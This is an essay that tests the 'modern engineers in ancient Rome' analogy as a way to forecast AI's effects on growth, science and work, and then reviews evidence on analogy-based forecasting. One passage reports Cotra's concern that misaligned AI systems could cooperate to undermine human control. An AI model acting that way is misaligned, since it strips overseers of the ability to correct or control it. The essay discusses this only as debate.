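AI adoption so far looks more like the adoption of electricity in 1905 than like an explosion. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI in under five years, while electric motors took ten years to go from a quarter to half of factory power. However, the figure for motors measured actual work,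 while a firm can count as using AI if a few employees use a chatbot.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (2026), 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted in 2026 that American growth was still about average and unemployment below 5 per cent.

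Software gives direct evidence of a bottleneck. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that Mert Demirer and colleagues found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. In Amdahl's formula, 2.8 times as much coding yields 1.3 times as many releases if coding makes up a little over a third of the work. People still had to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it, and downloads didn't rise to match.

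The evidence for acceleration comes mostly from AI companies' reports about themselves. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it accepted in May 2026. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside the company has checked them. If that 26 per cent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

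There is less independent evidence, and it is less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Epoch AI, a research group where Besiroglu and Erdil used to work, combines many tests into an index of AI ability. In September 2026 it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without speeding up. AI may already be helping to maintain that pace as research gets harder, much as economists think earlier inventions kept growth at 2 per cent.

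The six-month rise at Anthropic still deserves attention, partly because it resembles evidence that Narayanan said would change his mind. Cotra asked him to imagine finding that AI systems inside AI companies led teams and controlled large sums of money, and he replied that this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. Anthropic's own estimate of how much supervised research its AI leads falls well short of what Cotra described, but it points in the same direction.

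Revenue is harder to inflate, since customers have to pay. In 2025, Patel asked Besiroglu what would convince him that AI needed only minor improvements before it could transform the economy. Besiroglu said that even $100 billion in revenue, far more than OpenAI then expected, would not change his mind much, because he already gave revenue that high about a 40 per cent chance. About $500 billion would change his mind considerably.

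OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current sales scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief as quoted by Sherwood News. In September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August, also from an unnamed source, that Anthropic's had topped $65 billion. Together these sums are little more than 0.1 per cent of world output. They are also much smaller than the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, much of it in data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. In Cotra's loop AI's earnings would pay for more AI, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's earnings could cover only a small part of that investment.

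OpenAI's revenue would need to grow about another sevenfold to pass Besiroglu's test. At the growth rate these reports imply, that would take a little over a year, though few companies of that size have grown that fast for long. Erdil doubts that even very large revenue would prove much. He told Patel that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, and nobody takes that as a sign that oil is about to transform the world economy.

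## Where the Roman case fits AI and where it misleads

Steam, electricity and oil spread through the societies that first used them, but the twenty engineers' knowledge reaches Rome from outside, all at once, and is far ahead of anything there. People who compare advanced AI with a modern person in Rome usually have a gap like that in mind. But we can't use the comparison to forecast anything until we decide who the traveller is and who the Romans are.

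### Two ways to assign the roles

If AI is the time traveller and today's economy is Rome, the question is how fast knowledge can be turned into machines. XiXiDu and Yvain both used Rome in this way. The histories of Newcomen's engine, Saga's furnace and Muhammad Ali's mills bear directly on that question.

If we are the Romans in this comparison, the question is whether we could recognise what is coming. How an intelligent Roman would have understood an attempt to cast an engine cylinder then matters more than whether anyone could cast one.

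The same fact can suggest different lessons in the two versions. Rome's lack of cast iron would delay the engineers for years, so someone who thinks of AI as the traveller can take comfort in whatever AI still lacks. But Saga's first four castings produced nothing and the fifth produced a gun, so a Roman who took comfort in the early failures could be badly wrong.

### Discovery in mathematics

Modern engineers in ancient Rome would already know that steam engines work, whereas an AI in their role has to discover anything new. Knowing what works saves a great deal of time, as catch-up growth in Japan and South Korea showed, so a forecast based on Rome overestimates how quickly AI will produce new inventions. The comparison is less misleading when AI spreads existing knowledge. An AI that helps a village clinic diagnose malaria is passing on what doctors already know, much as an engineer would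 teach a Roman smith.

How much too fast this is depends on how good AI is at discovery. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of the 1,217 that Thomas Bloom lists on his website are still unsolved. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. Nobody had published a solution to any of them by August 2026, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. To solve one, a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

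Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, each in about 16 hours and for less than $250. The other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets, and it solved another three.

The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Much of the money was spent on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved.

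The test may also understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean takes a lot of work in itself. When an earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. By 29 October, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

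Company announcements are harder to interpret than Epoch's runs, because a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the company tried or what it spent. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say such demonstrations can't replace a systematic study. But the proofs are real results. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

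AI has improved at mathematics very quickly. About five years earlier, an OpenAI model scored 55 per cent on a test of simple word problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the progress partly to mathematics having exact rules and answers that are either right or wrong. A model can try a proof, see it fail and try again, thousands of times. Most other fields don't allow this, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about how quickly AI could improve an engine.

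### The disputed enzyme

Biology offers a harder test. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a large database, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

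Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he had first noticed the same enzymes in 2022 and that his group had been studying them for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) covers his account, and The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian report, gives more detail. Mestre says his group found the RNA molecules that go with the enzymes more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

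Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Outsiders can't check this without the company's records.

How well the Roman case fits depends on whether Claude drew on Mestre's drafts. If it did, it behaved like a traveller carrying knowledge that somebody else had worked out. If it did not, its agents found in less than a day something that specialists had thought worth four years of study, though they still relied on data that other people had produced in a laboratory.

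The 21 hours also covered only the search. Nobody has published an account of what the enzymes do. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's statement that human scientists perform all of its lab work.

CRISPR shows how long the rest can take. Japanese researchers noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, other scientists turned it into an editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in 2023. Few people were interested in the sequences for much of the first 25 years. AI might shorten that kind of delay considerably, because it can examine findings that few people are studying. It would have less effect on the eleven years between the tool and the medicine.

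### Which work needs experiments

These cases differ in how people can check an answer. A computer can check a proof. It can also run a program, but only users can show whether the program is useful. To find out whether a new alloy cracks or a drug works, someone has to make it and test it. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments need chips and time but no laboratory.

The Roman comparison is strongest for things that people have to make. If Sugitani had thought a hundred times as fast at Saga, he would have understood each failed casting sooner, but the furnace would have taken just as long to heat.

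Moderna's Covid vaccine is a modern example. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months.

Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than drug development or particle physics. It still thinks AI that matches human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

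Its best argument is that thinking can replace some experiments and improve the others. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Forethought estimates that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. Researchers with unlimited AI help could also reanalyse old data, spend far more effort on choosing each experiment, and run many experiments at once.

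But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over several decades. A simulation is most reliable where people have already done many experiments, and new technology often lies outside that range. Forethought also acknowledges that AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, while drug designers need to know more.

Forethought uses a simple formula to estimate how much a lack of laboratories would matter:

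research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is the amount of thinking, and P is the amount of physical work and equipment. If AI multiplied the thinking by 1,000 and nothing else grew, research effort would rise about 126 times. The exponent on C, 0.7, comes from the share of research spending that goes to people's pay. It is a reasonable guide when a laboratory hires a few more scientists, but nobody has tested it for a thousandfold increase. If every result needs a fixed amount of laboratory work, extra thinking stops helping long before it reaches that scale.

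The best counterargument is that materials, permits and testing take time. A large power station or an advanced factory usually takes one to three years to build even without permit delays, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Rules add to the delay. In 2020 the committee that advised American regulators on the Pfizer vaccine met almost a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because the law required 15 days' notice of the meeting. Forethought replies that a country that waived such rules would grow so fast that others would have to follow. This is plausible for factory permits, but learning whether a drug still works after five years takes five years under any rules.

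Robots could eventually remove much of this difficulty. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that they will come later than AI that can do office work, because people have recorded far less data about physical tasks. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers through phones with cameras and microphones, much as the engineers would direct Roman smiths. Forethought guesses that this might raise physical output about tenfold, but that depends on AI having enough tacit knowledge of the work to give useful advice.

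Once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, Forethought expects the number of robots to double in roughly a year, compared with six years for the last doubling. One of its estimates assumes robots that nobody has built yet and starts from the annual output of American factories, which is worth about half as much as their buildings and machines. If all of that output were new factories and robots, the stock would double in about two years, and it could double faster if the machines worked day and night under better management.

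Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that forecasters on both sides have put more effort into estimating how good AI will be than into estimating how hard particular technologies are to build. Historians have done better with Rome, where Landels and Devereaux examined the joints, fuel and metal that a steam engine needs. Estimating how intelligent the engineers were could not have replaced that work.

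### Copies, tools and customers

Another large difference is that a company that has trained an AI system can run a great many copies of it at once, while twenty engineers can teach only so many Romans. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the number of copies companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, with more efficient models multiplying it by ten and more chips by two and a half. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. If the twenty engineers multiplied 25-fold a year, there would be 12,500 of them after two years and nearly 8 million after four. Early in the third year, their total working time would exceed that of all Meiji Japan's foreign instructors combined.

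A forecast based on twenty people therefore predicts progress that is too slow for AI, at least on work that needs only a computer. But copies of one engineer all have the same gaps in their knowledge. If he has never poured iron, the other 8 million haven't either, and they still have to wait for the same furnace. Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems show that extra copies help with some problems but not others. It proved one problem in only one of three attempts, so running more copies made success more likely. On most of the other problems, every attempt failed.

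Rome also lacked most of the fuel, tools and buyers that the engineers would need, while AI arrives in an economy with power stations, chip factories and customers who already pay for it. Like Newcomen's engine at the coal mines, AI has several first uses in which its faults hardly matter. In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan explains that AI tools that write research reports are more useful than those that shop for people, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a wrong purchase costs money. Programming similarly suits AI because programmers can test code before they use it.

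A forecast based on Rome would be too slow for AI, because an industrial economy already sells chips, motors and steel pipes, which nobody in Rome could buy. An industrial economy does, however, put some obstacles in AI's way that modern engineers would not have faced in Rome, such as drug regulators and old factories that still make money.

### Built from inside, and with whose aims

A forecast based on the Roman case tends to make AI's arrival look too sudden. The engineers arrive with nearly two thousand years of knowledge, and the Romans have never seen an earlier version of them. AI companies, by contrast, release one model after another, and the public learns from each what the next might do. Users find the faults, competitors copy the successes, and governments can write rules.

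That could change if companies kept their best systems to themselves. Cotra worries that outsiders would then notice little until a far more capable system appeared, though Narayanan still expects the wider effects to be gradual. There is already some gap between what companies have and what they sell. OpenAI produced its hundreds of proofs in October with a model it had not released.

The travellers in Rome are also the only people with their knowledge. Narayanan doubts that an AI could be exceptionally good at running companies, because success in business depends on an advantage over rivals, and they could use the same AI. An engineer with a better pump could get rich in Rome, but he would lose his advantage if every Roman could hire a copy of him.

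This assumes that copies of an AI compete with each other on behalf of their users. Cotra thinks very capable AI systems could be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend, and might then cooperate to undermine human control instead. Narayanan thinks defences can improve along with AI, and that early warning signs will appear if people measure the right things, but Cotra is less sure of both.

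Travellers have aims of their own. Yvain's players want to be emperor, and most of their plans consist of deceiving people to get there. If AI systems have no such aims, a better comparison would be twenty engineers who do whatever their employer asks, and the important question would be who employs them. A forecast of conquest drawn from Rome depends almost entirely on whether AI systems have their own aims. This matters less for a forecast of economic growth, because a pump drains a mine equally well whoever wanted it built.

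| Feature | The engineers in Rome | AI today | A forecast drawn from Rome is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what works | They know from the start | It has to discover anything new | Too fast |
| Number and speed | Twenty people | A great many copies, which can work faster than people | Too slow, mainly for work on a computer |
| Fuel, tools and buyers | Mostly missing | Mostly present, apart from capable robots | Too slow |
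| Experiments | Limited by furnaces and materials | Limited by laboratories, trials and permits | About right, unless simulation or robots improve greatly |
| Arrival | From outside, all at once | From inside, one version after another | Unreliable, and usually too sudden |
| Aims | They have their own | Disputed | Unreliable, above all about conquest |

These errors affect different kinds of work, so they don't cancel out. In mathematics and much of software, AI has nearly everything it needs and can check its own answers, so the Roman comparison makes it look too slow. For a new medicine or engine, AI first has to discover what works and then wait for tests. The comparison may make AI look too fast at this work, because the engineers in Rome could skip the discovery.

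### If we are the Romans

If we are in the Romans' position, the engineers' speed matters less than what we could understand before they succeed. Narayanan thinks planning is pointless beyond a certain horizon. He says that in the 1760s it might have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but nobody could have predicted electricity or computers. He thinks a world in which AI runs every company is beyond our own horizon.

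Cotra replies that such a world might be only a few years away. Both could be right. About 115 years passed between the 1760s and the first public power stations. If technology advanced ten times as fast, the same amount of change would take less than twelve years, and someone could live through changes they could not have foreseen.

In a thought experiment from Forethought, everything from 1925 to 2025 happens ten times as fast. The first people walk on the moon in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think any faster, so Forethought also suggests imagining the century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If change came that fast, the Romans might understand the engineers and still not have time to respond.

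We have some advantages over the Romans. We know that an economy can change completely because it has happened, whereas the Romans' most recent example was the invention of farming, which nobody had recorded. We can also question AI systems and the people who build them. But AI still surprises specialists. Not long ago, according to Mint, people expected mathematics to be one of the last fields AI would transform.

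Mathematicians now have results they struggle to follow. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians may therefore have a correct answer without a readable explanation of it. Romans would be in a similar position if they had a working pump but only the manual for a different model.

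In October OpenAI also claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical basis of particle physics. It has not published the 1,147-page proof, because a committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that it is correct.

A Roman official who wanted to know whether the engineers would succeed could have asked whether their pump drained a mine more cheaply than men did, and whether local smiths could repair it. He would have learned little from a spinning sphere. Cotra made similar suggestions about AI to 80,000 Hours. She would like to know what share of the changes to an AI company's code is both written and reviewed mainly by AI, how much authority AI has over decisions, and whether the company is making discoveries faster than before. She would also measure whether a solar-panel factory that relies heavily on AI produces panels faster. She doesn't think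 test scores alone would alarm anyone, since models keep reaching the top of one test after another.

Companies have reasons to keep some of these figures private, since news of fast progress would attract imitators and news of slow progress would disappoint investors. Cotra would at least like them to publish their internal models' best test scores every three months, whether or not they are releasing a product.

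## How well analogies work as a forecasting method

Correcting the Roman case for its differences from AI is worthwhile only if past cases improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong tested this in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) by asking experts to predict how real disputes had ended. They found only one relevant earlier study, in which psychologists asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Most were too optimistic, but those who first recalled similar work were about twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

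### Predicting how disputes end

Green and Armstrong chose eight conflicts. In one, nurses threatened to strike after other hospital staff got large raises. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The researchers disguised the details where necessary and listed three to six possible outcomes for each.

They then emailed specialists in conflict and forecasting. Some simply chose the outcome they expected. Others described similar disputes, wrote down how each resembled the new one and how it differed, and scored its similarity from 0 to 10. For each dispute, they also marked which of the listed outcomes was closest to what had happened. The researchers took the outcome marked for the dispute each expert had scored highest as the final forecast, instead of letting the expert choose.

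| Method | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew only one | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert knew two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Analogies helped in seven of the eight conflicts. In 22 cases, however, the experts' own forecasts contradicted their analogies. Only 25 per cent of those forecasts were correct, whereas the researchers' rule would have got 45 per cent of the same cases right.

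Experts who relied on their own judgement got 32 per cent of forecasts right, no better than students. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports 32 per cent for students and 31 per cent for specialists in game theory. Role play was the best method, with 62 per cent of forecasts correct when students acted out the two sides of a conflict.

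The results for analogies are a little weaker than they look. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. They also counted 44 forecasts as unaided because the experts who made them could not think of any analogies. Including these in the results for analogies lowers the average to about 42 per cent. The 60 per cent comes from only 23 forecasts, yet Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* later gave it as the accuracy of structured analogies in general.

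AI forecasters also lack much of what helped these experts. Someone who has settled several pay disputes knows how they usually go, but nobody alive took part in the Industrial Revolution. In the experiment, experts forecast correctly 49 per cent of the time when they used analogies from their own lives or those of people close to them. When they knew the analogies only from other people's accounts, they were right 37 per cent of the time, not much better than unaided judgement. The experts also chose from a short list of outcomes, which AI forecasters don't have.

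The method probably applies best to disputes over AI, such as whether a union will accept automation or two governments will agree on limits. There are many past cases of both. Role play is also probably best suited to disputes, since it can show how negotiators might behave but not whether robots will get cheaper.

### How long until AI changes most work?

An outside view can correct a plan that is much too optimistic. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team that was designing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to prepare a proposal in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they made their estimate, Kahneman asked a member with experience of such projects how similar teams had done. The member said that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years.

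This worked because the earlier teams had all been doing much the same job. Forecasters call the set of past cases they use a reference class, and for AI it isn't obvious which one to choose. Suppose we want to know how long AI will take to change most work, counting from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The smartphone figures below come from Pew Research Center surveys.

| Reference class | Start | Finish | Years | Same period from 2022 |
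|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | First iPhone, 2007 | More than half of American adults own a smartphone, 2013 | 6 | 2028 |
| Electricity | Public power stations under construction in New York and London, 1881 | Motors supply half of American factory power, 1919 | 38 | 2060 |
| Industrial Revolution, from Watt | First commercial Watt engines, 1776 | Little more than a fifth of British workers farm, 1850 | 74 | 2096 |
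| Industrial Revolution, from Newcomen | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | The same, 1850 | 138 | 2160 |

The forecast dates range from 2028 to 2160, and all of them come from an outside view. They differ partly because the forecasts use different endpoints. Buying a phone takes an afternoon, rebuilding a factory takes years, and it took generations for most British families to leave farming.

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on the analogy. Generative AI spread faster than smartphones, with 40 per cent of American adults using it within two years of ChatGPT's release, while smartphones took about four years to reach 35 per cent. But its adoption had barely started by the standard of electricity, since people used it in at most 3.5 per cent of their working hours.

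The starting date matters just as much. Someone might argue that ChatGPT was closer to Watt's engine than to Newcomen's, and that AI's Newcomen engine was the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958. Adding 138 years to 1958 gives 2096 instead of 2160.

### "Reference class tennis"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's reference class with one of its own. His example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* is what happens when AI starts to improve itself. One LessWrong user had compared the idea to prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true, and concluded that nothing would happen. Yudkowsky could reply that self-improving AI belongs with the origin of life, and that anyone who expects things to continue as before will be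 badly wrong.

Robin Hanson, the economist who asked what someone in the 1500s could have done for us, put AI in a third class, the few occasions when growth suddenly sped up. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each change therefore sped up growth by a factor of about 57 to 270. Another change of that size would give an economy that doubles in three weeks to three months, though this is a very precise forecast to make from three past changes. (Yudkowsky cites Hanson's own estimate as one to two weeks.)

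Yudkowsky accepts the outside view when the cases are alike. If a student has always finished essays the day before the deadline, Yudkowsky would bet on the next one being finished then too, whatever the student plans. His test is whether the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other. AI fails this test because even the old cases, such as farming and animal brains, have little in common. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he told Hanson that people tend to pick an analogy after they have decided what the answer should be.

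Hanson replied that he had never meant to end the discussion, and had answered Yudkowsky's other arguments at length. He distrusts new concepts such as "self-improving" AI until people have shown that they work on familiar problems. His distrust is reasonable, because Yudkowsky would instead reason about causes and make only vague predictions, which are hard to score.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had a similar disagreement about whether AI's effects will arrive gradually. Christiano argued from the history of technology that a powerful machine usually follows a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. He therefore expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Yudkowsky argued from evolution. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, he said, but nowhere near a tenth of our effect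 on the world. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas AI companies are. That changes the question from which precedent to use to what caused the jump from chimpanzees to humans, which is easier to investigate.

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes at once, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for what the forecaster knows about the particular case. He would also like people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that someone chose the reference class.

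Suppose a forecaster gives electricity a weight of 50 per cent, smartphones 30 per cent and the Industrial Revolution since Newcomen 20 per cent. The average wait is

0.5 × 38 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 138 = 48 years

which gives 2070. The Industrial Revolution has the lowest weight but contributes 28 of the 48 years, because it took so long. A forecaster who averages the logarithms of the waits, so that a very long one counts for less, gets about 28 years, or 2050. Neither date is close to what any of the three classes predicts. It would be more informative to keep all three dates and say that the earliest has a 30 per cent chance of being about right. By the end of 2028, we could then see whether to lower that figure.

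The weights are hard to justify. *Combining Forecasts* suggests scoring each class out of ten for how many cases it has and how closely they resemble the new case. In its example, which forecasts whether a book will stay on a bestseller list, even the narrowest class has two past cases, while each class in the table above has only one. A broader class, such as the 15 technologies whose spread Comin and Hobijn measured, has more cases, but most of them resemble AI less than electricity does.

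Green and Armstrong's results are a further reason for caution. They tried four methods of combining all the experts' analogies, most of which gave more weight to the most similar analogies. Forecasts made this way were right 39 or 40 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for forecasts that used only each expert's closest analogy. Combining analogies helps when each adds information, but a poor analogy may dilute a good one.

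*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* discusses multicalibration, a better solution when there is a lot of data. It requires a model's predictions to be right on average within many overlapping reference classes at once. A hospital with records of thousands of patients could check a model this way, but there have been too few industrial revolutions to do the same for forecasts based on them.

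### One industrial revolution

Devereaux points out that people independently invented industry only once, in Britain. This limits what anyone can learn from that case, however well they know its history.

Suppose Britain in 1750 had ten features that might have mattered, including coal, cotton, cannon foundries and high wages. Any combination of them, from none to all ten, could be the set that industry needs. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible explanations, all consistent with Britain's success. If a second country had industrialised independently without four of these features, none of the four could be necessary, and only 2⁶, or 64, explanations would remain. Farming offers such a comparison, since Mexican farmers managed without wheat or oxen.

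Societies that did not industrialise provide less evidence about what industrialisation requires. China had coal and printing, so those two were not enough by themselves, but we can't infer from this whether industry could start without them. Countries that industrialised later don't settle the question either, because they copied earlier ones. Japan's success shows what a country needs to follow Britain, but going first may require more.

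The same problem affects any forecast that treats AI as a second industrial revolution. The forecaster has to decide which features of the first one will recur, and a single case isn't enough to settle that. They can still check individual steps in the argument. For example, the price of firewood in Diocletian's edict is evidence about whether a steam engine would have paid for itself in a Roman mine, even though no Roman ever built one.

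### Lists of likenesses and differences

Historians have long warned politicians about careless comparisons. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course on the uses of history, set out safeguards in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before deciding, officials should write down what they know, what is unclear and what they only presume. They should also list how any suggested precedent resembles the present case, and then how it differs.

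One of their examples is the American swine flu scare of 1976. A young soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. A list of differences from 1918 would have included that there was no known spread outside one army base, and that doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu.

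An analogy's usefulness also depends on whether the outcome of the earlier case is already known. Green and Armstrong describe how American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, because a similar port, Milford Haven in Wales, seemed safe. The officials looked at no other port, and Milford Haven had not been open long enough to show whether it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

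The lists also help in comparing AI with electricity. Both can serve almost any industry, and in both cases the first users fitted the new technology into old ways of working. But electricity needed new wires and motors in every building, whereas AI reaches people through computers they already own. AI might also help its owner redesign the factory, which a motor couldn't do. Both differences suggest a wait of less than 38 years. However, unlike a motor, AI doesn't do the same thing every time, so someone has to check its work for mistakes, which could slow its adoption.

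In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how leaders choose analogies, using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to explain why the United States went to war in Vietnam in 1965. The three precedents that mattered most were Munich in 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia; Korea, where American troops saved the South but drew China into the war by advancing too far north; and Dien Bien Phu in 1954, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French.

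Khong argues that the analogies shaped the officials' decisions and were not just used to persuade the public of choices already made. Officials learned from Munich that giving way would lead to a bigger war. They learned from Korea that intervention could succeed, but also that heavy bombing might bring China in again, which helps to explain why President Johnson chose to increase the pressure gradually. George Ball, a senior official who opposed the war, warned that America could end up like the French, but he persuaded few of the others.

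Khong's evidence also raises doubts about Neustadt and May's remedy. In June 1965 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent him a memo comparing France's position in 1954 with America's. It listed differences, such as French divisions over the war, and concluded that the cases were not fundamentally alike. Bundy had done much of what Neustadt and May would later recommend, but he used the result to dismiss the best warning available. Listing differences is more useful when analysts also do it for the precedent they prefer.

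Khong studied only one war, and it went badly, so his book can't show how often analogies mislead. But the officials he studied had lived through all three precedents and still used them poorly. There is no obvious reason to expect AI forecasters, who know their precedents only from books, to do better.

The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Social Theory for the Mid-21st Century* (2024) that people rely on analogies anyway because accepting or rejecting one takes much less effort than modelling a situation from scratch. But there is too much history to search without a theory of where to look. He thinks ancient history can still teach us how élites deal with each other, but he finds no analogy from before the steam engine useful for managing rapid technological change. By his rough estimate, technology improved by about 50 per cent every thousand years until 1500, whereas since 1870 it has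 more than doubled every generation. If he is right, Rome is a poor guide to how institutions will cope with AI.

### Working out the engineering

Forecasters can also study the future technology itself. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI proposes three steps:

1. Choose a particular technology and define it precisely.
2. State what AI can do, how many copies there are, and what robots or equipment they control.
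3. Estimate how long those AIs would need to build the technology, or what resources it would take.

The first and last steps belong to an older practice called exploratory engineering, in which people use known science to design machines that nobody can build yet. Epoch's best example is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 worked out how fast a rocket can go:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

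To escape the Earth, a rocket has to reach about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so a rocket that weighs one tonne empty would need about 12 tonnes of fuel, ignoring air resistance and the extra effort of climbing against gravity. Gunpowder has an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre a second at best, and the same rocket would need about 73,000 tonnes of it. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell which fuel might work, 41 years before any rocket reached space.

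Explaining how a technology could work is different from predicting who will build it or when. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke explained how three communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals to nearly the whole world. He thought this might be half a century away, but it took only about 19 years. He also expected people to live on the satellites, partly because somebody would have to replace the radio valves.

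Epoch admits that it chose successes, and that the failures might look much worse. The computer industry provides a less flattering case. For decades, each new processor had performed its steps faster than the last, and a forecaster taking the outside view would have predicted more of the same. But engineers could see physical obstacles. At two billion steps a second, light travels only 15 centimetres in one step, and smaller transistors were leaking more and more current. The increase in speed largely stopped around 2004.

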